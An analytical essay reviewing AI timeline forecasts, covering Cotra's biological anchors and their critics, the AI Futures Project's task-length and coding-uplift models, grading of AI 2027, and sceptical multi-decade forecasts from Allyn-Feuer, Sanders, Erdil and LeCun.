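Her new probabilities rose by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by one point a year in the 2040s. A reader found this slowdown surprisingly steep. The reply was that a spending boom cannot last if it fails to produce transformative AI. Once developers spend tens of billions of dollars on training, they can't keep multiplying the amount, so the yearly chance of success falls. The reader accepted that growth in spending would slow, but pointed out that nobody knows when, and that this uncertainty should smooth the probability curve.

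### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain's computation is a poor guide to what AI research will need, because developers will build AI by different means and the resources they need will depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. In 2022, Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The scientist observes that the moon already does so, and concludes that people will manage it once they can build ships as big as the moon.

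Yudkowsky expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra did, and once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them before then.

Cotra had partly allowed for this. She thought her model gave too little probability to advanced AI arriving later in the century, because by then the field would probably have found ways to build it other than enlarging the models of 2020. She also thought it gave too much probability to the near future, because regulation or other obstacles might delay it. She meant her estimate to fall between those two errors.

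Another defence, made by an early reader of the draft, is that anyone who distrusts the anchors can enter a different distribution for the computation required and keep the rest of the model. But *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) points out that this requirement is the hardest part to estimate. Without the anchors, forecasters can use the model to work out what their beliefs about difficulty imply, but it gives them no help in forming those beliefs.

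The same essay explains when rough estimates can be trusted. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of less than five. This fails if one of the guesses has no real connection to what it is supposed to measure. The essay's example is the evolution anchor. Nematodes account for more than 90% of its total computation, yet what individual worms computed has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved.

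The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected to this anchor for a different reason: the figure of 10⁴¹ covers only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the world the animals lived in, so the computation needed could be far higher. One possible reply is that a crude simulated world might be enough, and that engineers can search more efficiently than natural selection. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reviews criticisms of the figure and tries to replace it with an estimate based on thermodynamics.

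None of this changes Cotra's median much. If she had dropped the evolution anchor and redistributed its weight among the others, the median would have moved from 2052 to about 2049. If she had raised the anchor's estimate of the computation required, as Sempere's argument suggests, the median would have stayed at 2052, because almost all of that anchor's probability already lay after that year. The change would have affected the right tail of the forecast, where the anchor supports the view that AI might take a century.

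The decision to fix the model's size by comparison with the brain is harder to defend. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers could get better language models from the same computation by training smaller models on more data. This reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, but it raised the estimate in Cotra's framework, because a model of the brain's size now seemed to need more data than before. Readers of her update objected that a more efficient way to train AI should never make the forecast of its arrival later.

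### Why the date now looks twenty years late

Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. By then, most people who expected current methods to lead to AGI put its arrival between the late 2020s and the 2040s. AGI had not arrived, so he compared Cotra's forecast with these newer ones, and its median in the 2050s looked about twenty years too late.

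He blames the growth rates. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. (Cotra expected slower growth after 2025, once the first rush of spending was over.) Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold growth, made up of 3.6-fold growth in computation and a threefold gain from algorithms. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and assuming that each rate never changes, developers would reach the anchors in these years:

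| Anchor | At 3.6-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The faster rate makes every date earlier and brings the dates closer together. Estimates of difficulty that differ by thirteen orders of magnitude give dates 23 years apart in the first column and less than 13 years apart in the second. But the later dates in the second column are hard to believe, because limits on chips, power and money would probably slow the growth in computation before then.

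Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in growth. Cotra had assumed gains of about 30% a year, and the actual figure was closer to 200%. She had relied mainly on the OpenAI image-recognition result that Davidson also used, in which the computation required halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet measure their progress towards it directly and might have to solve several separate problems. Later research suggested adjusting for faster progress instead, because image recognition at that level had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced systems could still improve a lot.

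Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned this in passing at the time, while arguing that the forecast depended mostly on the price of computing continuing to fall. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single values for the algorithmic and price trends when it should have used distributions. As a result, its forecast was overconfident and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now favour.

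Alexander tested the model's sensitivity in 2022. He changed the weights on the anchors, sped up algorithmic progress, slowed the fall in prices and cut the spending limit to a tenth, and the median forecast moved only from 2052 to 2065. But some of these changes made the forecast earlier and others made it later, so the test didn't show how much the rate of algorithmic progress mattered.

### How fast algorithms improve

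Estimates of algorithmic progress still differ a good deal. The image-recognition result is about 1.7-fold a year, and a 2013 study of six fields implies between 1.3-fold and 1.9-fold. In the discussion of Cotra's 2022 update, a reader cited Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI for a doubling every year, and in 2026 Alexander used an Epoch AI figure of threefold a year. Alexander adds that the apparent speed can vary by a factor of ten depending on whether researchers measure it on an easy task or a hard one. Sarma and colleagues say this input is so hard to forecast partly because companies keep many of their improvements secret.

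With computation growing 3.6-fold a year, a goal that requires ten times as much computation takes about 15 months longer to reach if algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year, and just under a year longer if they improve threefold. Twelve orders of magnitude separated GPT-3 from the middle of Cotra's range, and over that gap the choice between the two rates changes the arrival date by almost four years.

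### Which assumptions about difficulty survived

Cotra's assumption that developers could keep improving AI by scaling up the methods of 2020 has held up well. So have her growth rates for spending and for computation per dollar, although her starting price for computation was wrong and she left out the growing length of training runs. Her estimate of the computation required remains untested. At Epoch AI's growth rate, effective compute passed the median of the lifetime anchor around 2025 without bringing a new industrial revolution, which counts against that anchor. The largest models of 2026 would be just below the bottom of the short-horizon range.

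Alexander goes further and argues that the shortest horizon is ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and is still not AGI. He seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's horizon is how long it takes to get useful feedback in training, but the measurements he relies on are of how long a task the finished model can complete. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, and can now do work that takes people hours, which is, if anything, evidence that short horizons are enough.

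He also argues that correcting the growth rates is almost enough to repair the forecast. His evidence is a calculation by John Crox, who put newer data into Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which accounts for AI speeding up its own development. The result was AGI in about 2030. But that date depends on a lower estimate of difficulty as well as on faster growth. According to Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), AI could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, and Crox took this as a sign that AGI needs less computation than the model had assumed.

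Critics and defenders also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm has arrived. Alexander thinks it has not, and that Yudkowsky was right about the date for a different reason, which is that existing methods succeeded early. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that AI companies changed their approach in about 2024, when they began to get better results by letting models compute for longer before answering. The essay cites estimates, gathered by the chatbot Claude, that GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that the gain from computing for longer was mostly a one-time gain, because long answers soon cost more than paying a person. Even a one-time gain is a problem for Cotra's model, because the model counts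 only the computation used in training.

About a week after the review, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relayed a further problem that the commenter David Schneider-Joseph had found. Cotra had compared engineered devices with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and concluded that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet the model treats the result as the requirement for 2020 algorithms and lowers it for each later year of progress. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

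The criticism applies to only part of the estimate, because Cotra also used scaling results from the models of her time and compared existing AI with animals. But the starting year matters more now that algorithms appear to be improving faster than she assumed. Moving the starting year by ten years changes the requirement by 1.2 orders of magnitude at her assumed rate, and by 4.8 at a threefold gain each year. The latter is more than the distance between the short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors.

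## The AI Futures Model, which measures difficulty in task length

Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs, because there was little other evidence from the AI of 2020. By 2025, forecasters could extend a trend in what AI systems could do. The AI Futures Project does this for a milestone it calls the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project measures the difficulty of building an automated coder by the length of task that it must be able to complete.

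The data come from METR, which times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, METR then fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

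Eli Lifland, a superforecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) why long tasks looked like the main obstacle. When the team began drafting the scenario in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except work that takes many steps, and that companies mainly had to train it for that. His median forecast for AGI's arrival was then 2027. It had moved later by publication, but changing the scenario's dates would have required a lot of rewriting.

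However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

### From a task length to a date

The simplest version of the forecast assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace. If H is today's horizon, H* the horizon an automated coder needs and T the doubling time, then

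wait = T × log₂(H* / H)

The best model METR had measured by May 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of about three hours. (The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives four hours, which would shorten the waits below by two or three months.) With 2,000 working hours in a year, the formula gives:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3 hours | Wait if T is 4 months | Wait if T is 7 months |
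|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 5.8 | 23 months | 41 months |
| One work-year | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months |
| Three work-years | 11.0 | 44 months | 77 months |
| 100 work-years | 16.0 | 64 months | 112 months |

If an automated coder requires a one-year time horizon and horizons double every four months, it arrives in mid-2029. Tripling the required horizon delays it by only about six months, while a seven-month doubling time delays it by more than two years. Kokotajlo wondered in December 2025 whether a one-month horizon might be enough or whether AI would need a horizon of a hundred years. Those requirements differ by a factor of 1,200, but the resulting arrival dates differ by less than three and a half years if horizons double every four months and by six years if they double every seven.

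The difficulty also depends on the success rate required. METR put the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least 2.4 doublings above its 80% horizon. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore adds ten months or more to the wait at the faster pace. If success falls off as METR's fitted curve implies, the model's 99% horizon is under four minutes, and requiring 99% success would add nearly two more years. The AI Futures Project uses 80%. A company that planned to do without human programmers might want a higher rate, although it could also have one AI check another's work.

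METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, which makes the trend harder to follow just as it approaches the levels that matter. It also costs far more to build longer tasks and time people doing them. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have basically given up on measuring this by 2027, and that forecasters might then be unable to tell steady growth from a sudden climb.

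### Whether the doublings get faster

The table leaves out any change of pace. The AI Futures Project names three reasons to expect one:

- Growth in computation and staff may slow, which would slow the doublings.
- AI may speed up AI research, which would make them faster.
- Each doubling may be easier than the last, even without help from AI.

The argument for easier doublings is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. Its horizon will then be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take

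4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

On this curve, AI reaches a one-year horizon after 25 months, a three-year horizon after 27 and a hundred-year horizon after 33, so the required horizon hardly affects the forecast any more. The starting point hardly affects it either. If the best AI of May 2026 could manage only one-second tasks instead of three-hour ones, AI would still reach a one-year horizon after 36 months, only eleven months later. The blogger titotal objected to the model behind *AI 2027* on these grounds, since a forecast that barely depends on how capable AI is today depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

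The choice of curve still makes a large difference in the newer AI Futures Model, published in December 2025. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the model has 33 parameters and that one of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and does not use time horizons this way. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential models of this kind as rigorously as they test climate models.

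When Kokotajlo assumed steady exponential growth and left his other settings unchanged, his date for the automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also assumed the four-month doubling time seen in recent data, it moved back to 2030. Horizons had been growing faster since 2024, which might have been the start of growth towards an infinite horizon. He thought it more likely that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not keep expanding it at that rate. Scores on other benchmarks had also begun rising faster, and nobody expected those to follow the same kind of curve.

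### When AI does the research

An earlier model, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model from 2023, focuses mainly on the second item in the list, AI speeding up AI research. Davidson extended Cotra's biological anchors, keeping her way of estimating how much effective compute AGI needs. He divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and let AI take over more of them as effective compute grew. The automated tasks add to the research effort, which improves software and raises effective compute further. With Davidson's settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that with newer data on computation and algorithms, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

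This feedback changes what a harder goal costs in time. Suppose that each order of magnitude of effective compute multiplies the speed of research by s, and that finding the improvements for the next one takes d times as much work. If the first order of magnitude takes t months, the one that follows n others takes

t × (d / s)ⁿ

Suppose t is ten months, about what fifteenfold yearly growth implies, and the goal is five orders of magnitude away. Without feedback or rising difficulty, the goal takes 50 months to reach, and one ten times harder takes ten months more. If d/s is 0.8, because AI speeds up research by more than the work gets harder, the original goal takes 34 months and the harder one only three months more. If d/s is 1.25, the original goal takes 82 months and the harder one 30 months more. So in a forecast that assumes strong feedback, a large error in the difficulty can change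 the date only slightly.

The real models are more complicated than this. Research needs computation for experiments as well as labour, and part of the growth in effective compute comes from buying more chips, which doesn't get harder in the same way that finding better algorithms does.

Davidson also used his model to forecast the length of the takeoff, which he measured from when AI can do 20% of tasks to when it can do all of them. A higher requirement for full automation lengthens the takeoff if the 20% point stays where it is, because AI has further to go. If both points move up together, the distance between them stays the same, but AI crosses it later. By then, developers may be unable to raise their spending as quickly, which would slow the takeoff. But they would also own far more chips, which Kokotajlo suspects would make a late takeoff extremely fast. In the AI Futures Model, by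 contrast, early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff, partly because its builders assumed that coding and research skill improve at related rates.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model combines METR's horizon trend with the kind of feedback Davidson modeled. It converts the trend into a relation between task length and effective compute, then calculates how much effective compute an automated coder would require, given an assumption about how long a task the coder must be able to complete. It then simulates how quickly a leading company will reach that level, given the company's compute, staff and help from AI. It repeats this many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

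Automating coding speeds up research only to a point, because a company that can write any experiment instantly still has to wait for computers to run it. The second stage of the model therefore tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's research taste and makes human researchers obsolete. The third stage covers how AI can then improve itself.

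Whether progress speeds up in that last stage depends on two opposing effects, as with s and d. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas become harder to find. The model behind *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the newer model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. The uncertainty is wide, with doublings getting shorter in 38% of simulations and shrinking at least as quickly as *AI 2027* assumed in 17%.

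Weaker feedback before the first milestone also made the newer forecast later. With Lifland's median settings, the *AI 2027* model had forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, for January 2027. The new model forecast it for December 2031. Three other changes accounted for about one year each of the five-year difference: revised settings, mostly for the horizon trend; slower expected growth in computation and staff; and the need for computation to run experiments.

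The remaining two years came from changes to how the model handles this feedback. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the rate of software research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. That leaves out diminishing returns, since a team that works twice as fast also uses up the easy discoveries twice as fast. The old model also overestimated how much AI would help in the years before full automation, partly because of a bug. Most of the five-year delay therefore came from better modelling, and little of it from evidence that AI would progress more slowly.

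### The forecasts of 2026

The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo changed his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland changed his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had adopted a shorter doubling time (4.5 months in Lifland's case) after METR revised its measurements and new models stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo had also lowered the required horizon because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple calculation above, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 to four months saves 14 months over 9.4 doublings, while cutting the required horizon from three years to one saves six to nine months.

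They also gave some weight to evidence from outside the benchmarks. Revenue from Anthropic's coding agent had reached $2.5 billion a year within nine months of release, and some company researchers they respected still expected automated AI research even sooner than they did.

By August the team had come to see what it called "huge weaknesses" in relying on task length, mainly the doubt about which length to require and the dispute over the curve. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to locate the automated coder. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company to a level that would suggest coding had been automated. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five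 months and a required uplift of 20. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

which leads to about May 2028. Their full model also allows for feedback and suggests a somewhat higher requirement of 32, which in the simple sum would add less than four months.

Using uplift removes much of the uncertainty about the goal, but forecasters still have to estimate current uplift, which is much less certain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study's range, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. The wait would be 44 months if uplift is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4. METR thought its study underestimated uplift because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, while Anthropic's staff may well overestimate it.

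A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post objected that uplift measures the wrong thing, because a company with no programmers would produce nothing even if AI made each programmer twenty times faster. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so rising uplift shows how close it is to doing all of the work. That seems reasonable for routine coding, but a task that only people can do might remain until very late and delay the milestone while uplift rises.

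All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the inputs and fed them into the same wider model, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, except that Lifland had seen those of the simplified uplift model. Lifland still moved his own forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. He also thought AI's poor judgement and imperfect alignment might become the bottleneck, in which case the difficulty of alignment would delay the capability milestone.

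The August post also settled that the dates are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. The team's earlier documentation had implied an allowance for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Anyone who wants a forecast of what will actually happen has to add an estimate of how likely a pause is and how long it would last.

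By then, readers had begun to ask why Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts still differed about as much as ever, even though both used the same model and evidence. In the discussion on the forum copy of Lifland and colleagues' post, a team member conceded that the continuing gap was somewhat concerning.

Their forecasts converged in the next update, on 10 November, when Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR had guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration there, and the team converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Lifland's earlier median for the superhuman researcher, quoted by Zvi, had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given even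 odds of one before 2029.

Task length plays little part in the November forecast. The team extended recent growth in research taste, coding uplift and the share of Anthropic's research done by AI, and got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also returned to the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, which implies that the simulated growth had been less steep.

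Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in the August model. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. A result this surprising is evidence that the model was wrong, but if there was good reason to trust the model, the 1.7 may also be too high. The team looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

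### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its authors to check their timing as well as their direction. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and estimated that the quantities it tracked were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Counting each prediction separately, without first averaging by category, would have given 75% or 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse scoring method. A note added in July raised the estimate to about 75%, and the August review gave a range of 70% to 90%.

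In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, coding automation comes in mid-2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the real dates to be later than the February calculation implied, because they thought growth in computation and staff would slow before help from AI made up for the slowdown.

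The largest miss was on how much attention the public would pay to AI. A commenter argued that this should not count towards a timeline, since public awareness does not make AI improve faster. The authors found no sign that China had merged its AI companies' projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which made reality look further behind on that measure.

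On the November estimate, that same measure is five months ahead of the scenario. The authors chose the measures and did the grading themselves, and a single estimate for one company changed the verdict from slower than the scenario to faster. *AI 2027* expected too much of 2025, and according to Epoch AI, so did forecasters as a whole. However, Todd's review, which covered eighteen months, found that most groups had expected too little.

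### How strong the feedback is

Naam thinks the figures AI companies have published about their own use of AI contradict the fast forecasts. AI could complete research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure already includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and failed tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart to the newest models gave horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than a hundred times too high.

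Part of this gap was predictable. METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Benchmark tasks also need clear rules for success, which real research often lacks. *AI 2027* had allowed for some difference between benchmark tasks and real research, but not one this large.

Lowering the starting point by a factor of 33 delays the forecast by only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the measured lengths at OpenAI reflect expert time, the required task length should fall too. An expert who is ten times faster would need about 200 hours for a work-year's task. Going from 16 minutes to 200 hours would take 38 months, the same wait as in the table.

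Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening. But four months is a short record, and researchers probably hand over harder and messier work as AI improves, which would hold the measured success rate down even while the models got better.

He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. He argues that part of it came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. METR had access to the company's internal data and came to a different view, but outsiders can't settle the matter because parts of METR's report are redacted.

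Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold takes far more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computation, which AI cannot multiply as easily as labour. If AI is contributing that much, a harder goal would delay the superhuman researcher only briefly. If most of the acceleration came from spending instead, the feedback is weaker than the November forecast assumes, and the forecaster must again estimate how difficult the remaining work is and how long companies can keep paying for it.

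## Arguments that advanced AI is far off, and Ord's case for a wide forecast

The AI Futures Project forecasts advanced AI by extending recent trends to a level chosen to represent it. Some forecasters think most of the difficulty lies in work those trends don't measure, and they expect advanced AI much later. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, defining it as AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at no more than the cost of a human worker.

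### Ten steps that must all succeed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
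| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail the effort | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI does not cause its own delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
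| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

The result is very sensitive to the inputs, so a forecaster who is moderately more hopeful about every step will reach a much higher total. The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 58%. If every step had a probability of 80%, the total would be 11%, and at 93% it would be almost 50%. The running cost affects the total most. If it were certain to fall far enough, the total would rise to 2.5%, whereas removing all five derailments would raise it only to 1.1%.

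Christiano objected that many of these steps can make up for one another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a very capable AI could manage with clumsy robots, so a shortfall in one area makes AGI harder without ruling it out. He compared the method to judging whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average by calculating the chance that all five are. That chance is 1 in 32, but the sum is above average half the time. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because they give the chance that every step succeeds, and AGI may not require every step. He also thought the list missed the most important route, in which AI automates research first and that research then solves the remaining problems, including robotics.

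Dependence between the steps can matter just as much. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AGI is easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and a 75% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 46% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 58% chance. Yet all ten succeed with a probability of 15%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. If she estimated the steps in order, she would have to raise her probability after each success, from 58% for the first to 66% for the second and 88% for the fifth. (Joe Carlsmith's chain of premises about catastrophe raises a similar problem.)

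Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had allowed for this. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, would have been far lower if they had not assumed success in the earlier steps. But their first five probabilities show no general rise, which suggests that they saw each step as a mostly separate difficulty. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since robots may be hard to build for reasons unrelated to algorithms.

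A reader pointed out another problem to Sanders. On these numbers, if the first five steps succeed, they probably do so only just before 2043, which leaves little time for anything to derail AGI afterwards. The authors thought that late success also meant even a short delay could push AGI past the deadline. Their answer works only if the first five probabilities describe a world without such disruptions. Christiano read the 70% for wars in roughly that way, as the factor by which thinking about war lowers the forecast, and said it would make just as much sense to list considerations that raise it.

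They thought running costs were unlikely to fall far enough, partly because of a comparison with the brain. Christiano took them to mean that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ useful operations a second, at least 100,000 times the middle value that Cotra used. He found this hard to reconcile with existing AI, which already matched people on many perceptual tasks with far less computation than that figure would imply. Sanders denied assuming that AI would have to simulate neurons precisely.

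He thought the biggest disagreement was over how quickly AI would improve itself, and the evidence since then favours Christiano. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic adds that AI cannot yet develop its own successor unaided, but METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic also favours Christiano.

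The robotics step has held up better. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun points out that there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. Sanders had argued that better software would not be enough. He said that companies don't employ people to operate robots remotely, even though plenty would gladly do it for a dollar an hour, which suggests that the machines themselves are inadequate.

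### Erdil's extrapolation from revenue

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, also expects a long wait, but the milestone he forecasts does not include robotics. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and a 30% chance that it happens within ten years.

Erdil distrusts forecasts that extrapolate from a general impression of how intelligent AI has become, because nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do all remote work. He prefers to extrapolate Nvidia's revenue, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the AI industry. His endpoint is the wages that AI would replace. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States, and he estimates about $20 trillion worldwide.

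If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then growth slowed tenfold. His preferred curve has the growth rate falling by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. If the goal is seven doublings away and the first takes a year, the wait depends on the slowdown as follows:

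| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years to the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50%, which is roughly straight-line growth | 127 |

Erdil says that any slowdown would lead to a wait of several decades, but in the table a mild slowdown adds only three years. His conclusion requires a fairly sharp slowdown. He had some evidence of one, because Nvidia's revenue had grown in a roughly straight line since early 2023, but he thought extrapolating that line was clearly too pessimistic.

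Erdil also considers how much hardware AI would need. AI has less of an advantage at tasks people find easy because evolution adapted the brain to them. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research that takes many steps. He therefore expects AI to need at least as much computation as the brains it replaces. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, against roughly 10²⁵ for all human brains. He thinks $10 trillion a year could buy ten times the human total in 20 years. Automating remote work should take less computation than this, because most people don't do remote work.

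A fast feedback loop in AI research would undermine the extrapolation. Erdil doubts this will happen, because a researcher's job is messier than writing code and experiments need computation and data. He gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computation no more than doubled. METR reported nothing close to this at Anthropic. But Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy, and a 1.9-fold speed-up in 2026 counts against that.

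His doubts about messy work have held up better. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure it by having AI run simulated vending machines, organise events, and manage a real café and shop. As of July, Wiblin said models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

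### Missing abilities

LeCun thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because, according to Fortune (2025), he believes they predict text without truly understanding the world. He wants to build "world models", which predict the results of an action so that a system can compare plans before acting. These would have to learn from video and other sensor data as well as text. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in April that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path. He has a financial interest in this view, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop the alternative.

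The lack of household robots fits LeCun's claims about the physical world. His broader claim, that almost no AI agents can predict the results of their actions, is harder to reconcile with agents that write software, test it and correct their own mistakes. Even if he is right that language models can't reach human level, they might still help researchers find a method that can. His forecast therefore also depends on language models not speeding up that search much.

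He also argues that AI is probably harder than researchers now expect, because for 70 years it has proved harder than they expected. This resembles Davidson's use of past failures and is a reasonable starting point. But in the eighteen months that Todd reviewed, most forecasters had expected AI to be harder than it proved to be.

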